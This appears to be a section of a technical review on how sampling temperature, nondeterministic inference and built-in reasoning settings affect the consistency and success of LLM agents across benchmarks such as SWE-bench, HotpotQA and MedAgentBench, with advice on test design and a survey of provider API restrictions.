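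Newer models also vary between runs, more on some tasks than on others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each data-analysis task and grouped the tasks into tiers by the correct decision, such as going ahead or stopping. GPT-6 Astra was steady on the "stop" tier, where its pass@3 and pass^3 were equal. Claude Sonnet 5 was unreliable on the "go" tier and steadier on "stop", while GLM-5.3-Flash showed the opposite pattern.

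### Different paths to the same answer

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran ReAct agents on 200 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. The agents could search for document titles, retrieve a document or submit an answer. Four models each attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total.

The table gives the average number of distinct action sequences in ten runs and compares questions where the agent used at most two sequences with those where it used four or more.

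| Model | Accuracy | Distinct sequences | Accuracy with at most two | Accuracy with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |

All four models were much more accurate when they kept to one or two paths. Much of this gap in accuracy comes from the difficulty of the questions, since harder ones can cause both more searching and more mistakes. On the 132 questions the models found easiest, the gap shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude.

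By the second step, Llama's runs had diverged on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right 71.7% of the time on questions where its runs diverged this early and 85.8% of the time on the rest. Its runs followed four or more different sequences of steps on about half the questions, but its most common answer was still correct on nearly three-quarters of those.

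An agent can also be consistently wrong. Claude had used at most two sequences on about 61% of the questions where its most common answer was wrong. Such consistent errors limit how much voting can help. Taking the most common answer from three runs raised accuracy by no more than 2 points for any model, much less than self-consistency had improved PaLM's arithmetic. Mehta got a larger gain by having agents answer only when three runs agreed. Accuracy then rose to between 87% and 88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions.

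This filter raised Gemini's accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. Yet the number of paths distinguished right answers from wrong ones better for Gemini than for any other model. Either agreement on the answer or agreement on the path can be the better guide to whether an answer is wrong.

Mehta also varied the temperature, but on only 20 questions with five runs each. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the average number of distinct sequences.

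| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85%, 1.0 | 87%, 1.6 | 85%, 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 85%, 1.4 | 87%, 1.5 | 87%, 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82%, 2.3 | 83%, 2.1 | 82%, 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75%, 1.0 | 76%, 2.0 | 75%, 2.2 |

Accuracy moved by at most 2 points, while the number of paths more than doubled for Gemini and rose by almost half for Llama. This fits the prediction that temperature changes the path more than the success rate when many paths work. The test is too small to be conclusive, because one question going from always right to always wrong would change accuracy by 5 points.

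An older model, GPT-4o, gained 9 points at temperature 0, the largest effect of any model in the study. If that test was as small as the others, the whole gain could come from two questions.

### The same tools with different arguments

Two runs can call the same tools in the same order and still do different things, such as emailing different people. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, therefore measured the choice of tools separately from the arguments, the details an agent supplies to each tool. Six models attempted each of 19 office tasks ten times. The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

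Yagubyan compared the sequences of tools in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. If one run searches the emails, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact lookup, their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. To compare the arguments in two calls, Yagubyan divided the number they shared by the number of distinct arguments across both.

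Average similarity was 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments, but the two scales are not directly comparable. If two calls each have two arguments and differ in one, they share one of three distinct arguments and score only 0.33.

Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where tool similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. Agreement on arguments did not significantly predict success. Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, are harmless. But the scoring checked only certain key arguments, so a harmful difference in any other argument would have counted as harmless.

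Argument similarity was also lower for deliberately vague requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings, than for the others (0.52 compared with 0.72). All the runs used a temperature of 1, so the experiment cannot show how much of the variation a lower temperature would remove.

### Sixty thousand attempts at software tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues ran by far the largest of these experiments. They combined three models with two programs for running the agent loop, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, and tested each combination at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developer recommended. Each combination attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times at each temperature, producing 60,000 trajectories. The table gives average success rates, with the standard deviation across the ten runs in brackets.

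| Model and program | Recommended temperature | Success at that temperature | Success at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
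| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower with greedy decoding in one program and 15 points lower in the other. With ten runs at each temperature setting, both differences are more than 20 times their standard error. Devstral-2's score did not change, and Qwen3-32B's changed by at most 1.6 points.

DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding agents. With R2E-Gym, it beat the original model by more than 10 points at the recommended temperatures. At temperature 0 it scored 3 points lower, so a researcher who tested both models only at 0 would have concluded that the fine-tuning had done harm.

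The choice of program had a still larger effect on Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of the tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. One possible reason is that nano-agent allowed up to 500 tool calls per run and R2E-Gym only 100.

Lowering the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more repeatable. The standard deviation stayed the same or rose in all six comparisons. With R2E-Gym at temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of the tasks on one attempt but about 60% within five attempts. If greedy decoding and the environment had both been deterministic, Devstral-2 would have solved no additional tasks on the extra attempts.

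### Why runs at temperature 0 differ

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but rounding differences can still reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts that it adds up at the same time, and the rounding depends on how it splits them. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the split depends on how many requests the server is processing together.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the numbers computed for a request can change depending on which other requests are processed with it, even if the same group of requests produces the same numbers every time.

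Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, gave three clinical prompts to two small models on their own computer, using greedy decoding with and without a fixed random seed, which made 12 combinations. When they sent one request at a time, all 20 responses in each combination were identical. When they sent other requests alongside, four combinations each produced two or three different responses. Responses to the prompt that asked only for a number from a patient's notes never varied, probably because there was only one natural way to answer it.

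A fixed seed cannot solve this problem, because it controls only the random draws, not the arithmetic. Software can solve it by doing the arithmetic the same way regardless of the other requests being processed. Thinking Machines published such software in 2025, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that model-serving programs have begun to adopt it. Even with this software, an agent can receive different observations if, for example, a command takes longer than usual and times out.

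Small differences between an agent's runs can quickly become large ones. Bjarnason and colleagues found the first token at which each pair of runs differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median was the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th at temperature 0.6 and the 32nd at temperature 0. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) delayed the split, but the runs still usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory, before the agent had taken any action.

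In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Paginator, the class in the Django web framework that divides lists into pages. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs. Then the model planned to search for the Paginator class in one run and to check Django's source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and later put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

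The runs first diverged in the wording of a thought, at token 94, and the difference reached the environment through the first command. The runs also made many later choices, so this difference alone may not have decided the outcome.

### Different medical orders, same failing score

An agent's final action can vary between runs even when its score doesn't. Bellibatlu and colleagues used MedAgentBench, in which an agent reads real, de-identified patient records and places orders, such as a referral or a dose of medication. They ran 50 tasks five times with each of two models at each of two temperatures, 0.05 and 0.7 (1,000 runs in total), and compared the orders the agents placed.

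The main measurements cover only what the paper calls ordering groups, the sets of five runs in which at least one run placed an order. The paper leaves out the other sets because they contain no orders to compare.

| | Qwen3-4B, T = 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, T = 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, T = 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering groups | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Groups with any difference in orders | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
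| Groups with an order in some runs only | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Groups with different clinical content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pairs of runs with different orders | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |
| Average success rate, all 50 tasks | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

Llama's orders differed in 11 of 21 groups at the lower temperature and in all 43 at the higher one. Part of this increase came from tasks on which it placed no orders at the lower temperature. But of the 20 tasks where it placed orders at both temperatures, ten changed from consistent to inconsistent and none changed the other way.

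In 22 of the 43 groups at temperature 0.7, all five runs got the same failing verdict even though their orders differed. The success rate fell by only 4 points, so it barely reflected how much the agent's behaviour had changed.

Some of the differences were mechanical. The agent sometimes sent a referral to the server's general address instead of the one for referrals. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to both, the server created it at one address and rejected it at the other. MedAgentBench doesn't carry out orders and reported success either way, so the agent had no reason to correct itself.

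Runs also differed in what the agent ordered or recorded. For a patient with low magnesium, one run requested a gram of medication, while another recorded an observation. In a different task, three runs recorded a blood pressure of 118/77 differently, one as a pair of numbers, one as 118 alone and one as 77 alone. Yagubyan's finding that differences in arguments are harmless does not hold for tasks like these.

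The models were small, and the researchers had compressed their weights to four bits each so they would run on an ordinary graphics card. In a repeat of the Qwen test at temperature 0.7 with eight-bit weights, 12 of 22 groups had differences, about as many as with four-bit weights. Orders no longer went to different addresses, but more orders were missing from some runs.

Unlike a standard ReAct agent, the agent also wrote requests to the server directly, without having to write a thought before each one, so the results can't be used to tell whether thoughts would have made the orders more consistent. No agent succeeded in every run of a task while changing the content of its order. The study therefore shows that these models fail inconsistently, but not that a capable agent would vary its orders while succeeding every time.

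### Repeated actions in diffusion-model agents

Most language models generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in many at once, beginning with those it is most confident about. In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on two such models, LLaDA and iLLaDA, often repeated an action that had just failed. They attribute this to the failed action already being in the context, which makes copying it an easy way to fill the blanks.

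To test this, they took 208 situations from ALFWorld in which an agent had got stuck and replaced the task with other tasks. If a model's choice of action depends on the goal, a new goal should often change which action it prefers. LLaDA switched between the repeated action and an alternative in 6.6% of cases, compared with 44.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model. The comparison somewhat favours Qwen, because Qwen had chosen the alternative actions.

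Qiu and colleagues ran LLaDA at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.9, and iLLaDA at 0.9 and 1. They compared each model's two temperatures on four benchmarks, using three ways of choosing actions. In 21 of the 24 comparisons, the agent repeated itself more at the lower temperature. The temperature range is narrow, so the result provides no evidence about greedy decoding.

Agents that repeated themselves less did not reliably succeed more often. When agents carried out the first valid action they generated, LLaDA's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 6.5% to 8.7% at the higher temperature, while iLLaDA's fell from 5.5% to 4.7%. One method of choosing among several actions made iLLaDA repeat itself less at a temperature of 0.9 but cut its success rate to below 1%.

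A better method had the model estimate how well each candidate action, together with the history, predicted the task description. The agent then favoured actions with high scores. This raised LLaDA's success rate on ALFWorld at temperature 0.9 from 8.7% to 16.2%, and produced the least repetition in every setting.

### Sampling several actions and choosing one

A higher temperature is more useful if the system can reject the bad actions that result. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Trials and Errors*, built such a system for a simulated robot arm that puts objects into a cupboard. One model proposes several actions, a second scores each from 0 to 100, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The main measure was the share of objects that ended up in any compartment.

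| Sampling temperature | Objects placed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% |
| 1.25 | 60.0% |
| 1.5 | 59.8% |
| 1.75 | 49.5% |
| 2 | 47.0% |

At temperature 0, the candidates are in principle identical, so the second model has nothing to choose between and the result is almost the same as with a single candidate, which gave 53.0%. Using six candidates instead of one raised the result to 60.0%, while using ten gave 58.8%. Above a temperature of about 1.5, too many candidates were incoherent or physically impossible.

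The benefit of generating several candidates depends heavily on how well the judge chooses among them. If each of six candidates has an independent 20% chance of being good, at least one will be good 74% of the time. A perfect judge would then pick a good candidate 74% of the time, compared with 20% for a judge that picked at random. Hong and colleagues gained 7 points from six candidates, well short of what a perfect judge could add if the candidates were independent.

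The two models also kept learning from the results during each run, so a higher temperature may have helped partly by giving them more varied experience. The researchers found the best temperature on the same benchmark they used to report the result, so 60.0% is probably slightly too high.

### Why the results differ

Raising the temperature from 0 improved DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 to 15 points, lowered GPT-4o's by 9 and made little difference to most other agents. The range of temperatures tested explains some of these differences. Devstral-2's higher setting was only 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, the more likely one has a probability of 0.88 at 0.2. Devstral-2 might still do better or worse at 1.

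The rest probably depends on how often each model's most probable plan works. In a mixed set of tasks, gains and losses from sampling can cancel out. This may be why temperature barely changed the average results in the hardware-design benchmark or how often agents used the solution files left for them.

Training may explain DeepSWE-preview's large drop at temperature 0. The model learned by reinforcement learning, which typically rewards a model for doing well when it samples and may do nothing to make its single most probable path a good one. At temperature 0, the agent may also reach situations it rarely met in training, such as repeated commands. Bjarnason and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they give the temperature recommended for using the model, not the one used to train it. Gerstmayr and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why temperature hardly affected the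 two Gemma 4 models in their simulation tasks, since the developer recommends high temperatures for some uses.

Temperature seems to have little effect on recent models when they only have to answer a question. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions with four models, including Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 31B, and kept every other setting fixed. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for each model.

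A selection step changes which temperature is best. A single run must use whatever the model samples, whereas the robot planner could discard five of its six candidates. A coding agent can likewise make several attempts and keep one that passes the tests. Without such a check, a temperature of 1.25 still makes the actions more varied, but nothing filters out the bad ones. The bandit agent that stopped neglecting the best arm at 1.5 is a partial exception, because its problem was that it had almost never explored.

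### How to test an agent

The temperature setting may have no effect, so that is the first thing to check. In Mehta's initial runs at 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro produced identical action sequences more than 99% of the time. This changed when Mehta also set top-p to 0.95. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, which says that setting a temperature causes no error but has no effect. Sending one open-ended prompt 20 times at a low and a high setting will usually reveal such problems.

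A reasonable first test uses temperatures of 0, 1 and the developer's recommended value. If the developer recommends 1, the third temperature can be about 0.5. Systems that generate several actions and select one are also worth testing at 1.25. The model version, prompt, top-p, top-k and step limit should stay the same, and the environment should return to the same starting state before each run. Each repeat needs a different random seed, because reusing a seed mostly repeats the same draw. If the agent will share a server with other users, the test should include other traffic.

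To measure what thoughts contribute, the tester should run the agent with and without them at every temperature. Otherwise, a benefit that exists only at temperature 0, perhaps because thoughts help the agent escape loops, could look like a general one. Neither Mehta nor Bjarnason and colleagues made this comparison.

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference that matters. If σ is the standard deviation between runs of the whole benchmark and Δ is the difference to detect, the number of runs needed at each setting is about

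n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)².

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical σ of 1.5 points with 500 tasks, which leads to these numbers:

| Difference to detect | Runs of the benchmark at each setting |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

A smaller benchmark is noisier. With 100 tasks, σ would be about 3.4 points, so ten runs at each setting could detect a difference of about 4 points. This is a sensible minimum for most purposes. A single run is not enough to rank similar models. When Mehta repeatedly picked one run per question at random, the order of the four models was wrong 29.3% of the time.

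More runs reduce only the uncertainty about how the agent does on the tasks tested. To learn how it would do on other tasks of the same kind, the tester needs more tasks. A tester looking for the best temperature should also choose it on one set of tasks and report the result on another.

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* excludes runs in which the account ran out of credit, the test environment crashed or the agent made no tool calls. However, an agent may make no tool calls because it talked about the task without acting, which is the agent's own failure. Testers should therefore exclude a run without tool calls only if the logs show a technical fault.

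For each task, the comparison should then cover all three outcomes:

- **Path:** the tools or commands the agent used, in order, and the step at which runs first differed.
- **Final action:** the answer, order or change to the code, after removing differences that don't matter, such as timestamps.
- **Success:** pass@1, together with pass^k for a k that matches the intended use.

For paths and final actions, the share of pairs of runs that differ is a better measure than the share of tasks with any difference, which grows with the number of runs. Suppose an agent places one order in 90% of runs and a different one in the other 10%. The chance of seeing both orders is about 41% in five runs and 65% in ten, but the expected share of pairs that differ is 18% in either case. Counts of distinct paths also grow with the number of runs, so Mehta's figures from five runs are not comparable with those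 from ten.

An agent can have the same average success rate at two temperatures but solve different tasks at each. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore records whether the agent solved each task in every run, and applies McNemar's test to the tasks whose status changes between settings. If temperature made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely. Ten changes in one direction and none in the other would happen by chance about once in 500 tests. A split of six to four would be no evidence of an effect.

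## Built-in reasoning and temperature settings in current models

Testers can no longer run all of these comparisons on many current commercial models, because developers have built in reasoning, often with no way to switch it off, and several newer models don't let users set the temperature. The developers' documentation describes these restrictions and shows what has happened to zero-shot chain-of-thought and ReAct in deployed systems.

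### Reasoning that no prompt requests

In 2022, text-davinci-002 wrote its reasoning and its answer as one piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude models instead reason in separate "thinking blocks" before they answer, and models from Claude 5 onwards do so by default. The model decides on each request whether to think, so a simple question may get an answer with no thinking block.

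Anthropic never returns the full reasoning. A developer can get a summary written by a different model, or an empty block with an encrypted copy of the reasoning attached. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar encrypted signature with an optional summary, and according to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's API doesn't show the reasoning tokens either. Researchers checking whether an agent acted on its reasoning therefore have at most a summary, which may omit the part that led to the action.

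Some of these models no longer accept the 2022 prompts in their original form, which supplied the start of the model's answer. Kojima and colleagues started the answer with "Let's think step by step", and Yao's code started it with "Thought 1:" for the model to complete. Claude models since version 4.6 return an error for such requests, and Google introduced the same rule with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite.

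The phrase can still go in the user's message. But several Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, may refuse a request to reveal their internal reasoning in the answer. A ReAct prompt that requires a written thought before every action might resemble such a request.

### The ReAct loop inside the API

Anthropic calls reasoning between tool calls "interleaved thinking". In one of its examples, the model must find out why a login test fails after an hour and fix the problem. The model reasons about a tool's result, writes a short note that the code never refreshes an expired token, and calls a tool to edit the file. The developer's program makes the edit and returns the result, and the model can then think again.

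The order is the same as in ReAct, but the prompt needs no exemplars and the model decides when to think, so its thoughts are more like the sparse ones in the ALFWorld prompts than the dense ones for Wikipedia questions. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, most of the reasoning usually occurs in the first request after a new user message. The model can skip reasoning in later requests that only process tool results, even at the highest settings.

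Such an agent somewhat resembles Kim and colleagues' agent, which planned once and then acted, although Anthropic gives no figures for how often its models produce reasoning before an action.

The model writes the note about the expired token as a progress update for the person watching, separate from its reasoning. If the program returns the note with later requests, the model receives it in full, so the note can influence later actions as a ReAct thought would.

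Some newer features depart from ReAct's strict alternation of thoughts and actions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the earlier GPT-5.6 can write a program that calls several tools and passes results between them. OpenAI recommends this where the steps don't need fresh judgement and a ReAct thought would therefore add little. GPT-6 can keep reasoning or call other tools while it waits for a result, so it may choose an action before the previous observation arrives.

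### What happens to earlier thoughts

All three companies let a model continue from its earlier thoughts during a series of tool calls if the developer's program handles the history correctly. Anthropic requires the program to return each thinking block unchanged. Google's *Get started with Gemini 3* compares the encrypted signature to a saved state from which the model resumes its reasoning. A tool call without its signature causes an error. OpenAI tells developers who manage the history themselves to keep every item the model produced.

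The rules differ more once the user sends another message, or if the program edits the earlier history.

| Company | After a new message from the user | If the program has edited the history |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Newer models keep earlier thoughts; Haiku 4.5 and some other older models drop them | The newest models can return an error, or drop the affected thoughts if the developer chooses |
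| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 keeps earlier thoughts by default; earlier models drop them | OpenAI advises keeping the history unchanged |
| Google | Gemini 3 can use earlier thoughts if the program returns their signatures | The API drops the affected thoughts without an error |

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* adds that ordinary chat still works without the signatures, but with weaker reasoning. Changing models can also remove thoughts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that no other model can read these two models' thoughts, so a conversation that moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 continues without those thoughts.

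A program can therefore lose an agent's thoughts without anyone noticing. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the developer of the open-weight model MiniMax-M2 reports that applications often failed to send the model's earlier thoughts back to it, and blames a widely used API format that had no way to return them. The model does worse without these thoughts, so two of its benchmark scores may differ only because one program kept them and the other did not.

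Encryption also means that people can't correct an agent by editing its thoughts, the way Yao and colleagues did. Anthropic doesn't allow developers to edit thinking blocks, and its API ignores any text they add to an empty block. Experiments that replace an agent's reasoning, such as those of Okcu and colleagues, need an open-weight model or thoughts written as ordinary text.

### Effort settings instead of "think step by step"

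Developers now control reasoning mainly through a setting that Anthropic and OpenAI call effort and Google calls the thinking level. Google announced its version for Gemini 3 in November 2025 (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*).

| Company | Levels, lowest to highest | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Low, medium, high, xhigh, max | High on most models; medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
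| OpenAI, GPT-6 family | None (some models only), low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Medium on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra |
| Google | Minimal, low, medium, high (not all on every model) | High on Gemini 3; medium on 3.6 Flash; minimal on 3.5 Flash-Lite |

The amount of reasoning can vary at the same level. At low effort, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. At max effort, it thinks most readily and with no limit on length, but it may still skip thinking on some requests. For agents that use tools, Google recommends raising Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's thinking level from minimal to medium or high, because otherwise the model may stop using tools too early.

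Wording still has some effect on how often a model thinks. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message that needs more thought, for instance when an agent has to plan. This is consistent with the small effects of "Let's think step by step" in recent tests, which measured how often the model was right.

Requests for less thinking are less dependable. Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's testing the same instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. A prompt that produces an action-only agent on one version may therefore not do so on the next.

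Changing the effort setting is also an imperfect way to test the value of thoughts. On Claude, it changes how much work the model puts into the whole response, so an agent at low effort may differ in more than its reasoning. Default settings can also distort comparisons between models, because Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to high.

### Who can still set the temperature

Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0, although the setting accepts values from 0 to 2. Google says it optimised the model's reasoning for the default, so a lower temperature may cause looping or weaker performance, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning. Pipis and colleagues found looping at lower temperatures in other models, but Google publishes no test for Gemini.

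Google says that its API ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for later models, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and that future generations will return an error instead. To make output more predictable, Google suggests putting explicit rules in the instructions. Its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* also suggests using the thinking level or a fixed output format. A fixed format can ensure that a medical order includes a dose, but the agent may still choose different doses on different runs.

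Anthropic's newest models reject any temperature other than the default. From the API version dated 21 October 2026, any request that sets a temperature, even the default, returns an error on every Claude model. With earlier API versions, some older models still accept other temperatures, but only when thinking is off.

OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from requests to GPT-6 models unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that level, so their temperature can't be changed. Older reasoning models also generally accept no sampling settings, according to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

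| Model | Can built-in reasoning be switched off? | What happens if a request sets a temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Error, except for the default in older API versions |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below | Error, except for the default in older API versions |
| Gemini 3 | No | It takes effect, but Google advises 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No | The API ignores it |
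| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Supported only with reasoning off |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers controls the software that draws each token, so the developer can only recommend a temperature, such as 0.6 for Qwen3-32B. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still disable the temperature setting, as DeepSeek does for its reasoning model.

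### Users who want low temperatures back

Some developers object to losing the setting. *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, an unsigned post on Google's developer forum, argues that writing code requires a temperature between 0 and 0.2. In *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, another thread on the forum, a user says that longer contexts need lower temperatures and that the model is unsuitable for long chats without them.

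Neither thread includes a test, so they are weak evidence that low temperatures improve code. The longer post is mostly about getting the same code each time, which is a different benefit. It also wrongly lists Claude Opus 4.8 as giving full control over temperature. Anthropic's documentation lists it among the models that reject other values.

Tests of coding agents by Bjarnason and colleagues showed that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical code from run to run. The best evidence for the users' view comes from the mechanics simulations by Gerstmayr and colleagues, where most models did better at low temperatures. But those models ran without built-in reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about Gemini 3.6 Flash, which always uses some.

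### What experiments remain possible

Documentation is good evidence of what an API accepts, which anyone can check by sending a request, but weaker evidence of what works best, because the advice seldom comes with published tests. Anthropic, for example, states that keeping earlier thoughts does not harm performance, but gives no figures. That may be true of Claude, but in *Reason to Play* at least one model did slightly better without its earlier thoughts.

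Documentation can be unclear about whether a model uses the temperature setting. Google's guide to Gemini 3 gives a temperature range of 0 to 2, but its code examples use Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the setting. A researcher could run an old script on that model at temperature 0, get no error, and report a setting that had no effect.

Nobody outside the companies can extend Mehta's comparison of three temperatures to Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 3.6 Flash or GPT-6 Astra. Testers can run a partial version on GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna with built-in reasoning off, varying the temperature and comparing an action-only agent with one that writes thoughts as ordinary text. The results may not apply to the same models with built-in reasoning on.

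When Claude chooses whether to think, comparing the steps where it thought with those where it didn't can be a misleading test of whether thinking helps. Claude tends to think on harder requests, so its actions after thinking could look worse even if the thoughts helped.

Repeatability can still be measured where the temperature is fixed, but only by running the same task many times. Ten identical results don't rule out frequent variation. An agent that departs from its usual final action in 26% of runs would still take the usual action in all ten runs about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. An agent that does so in about 10% of runs would have the same 5% chance of producing 30 identical results.
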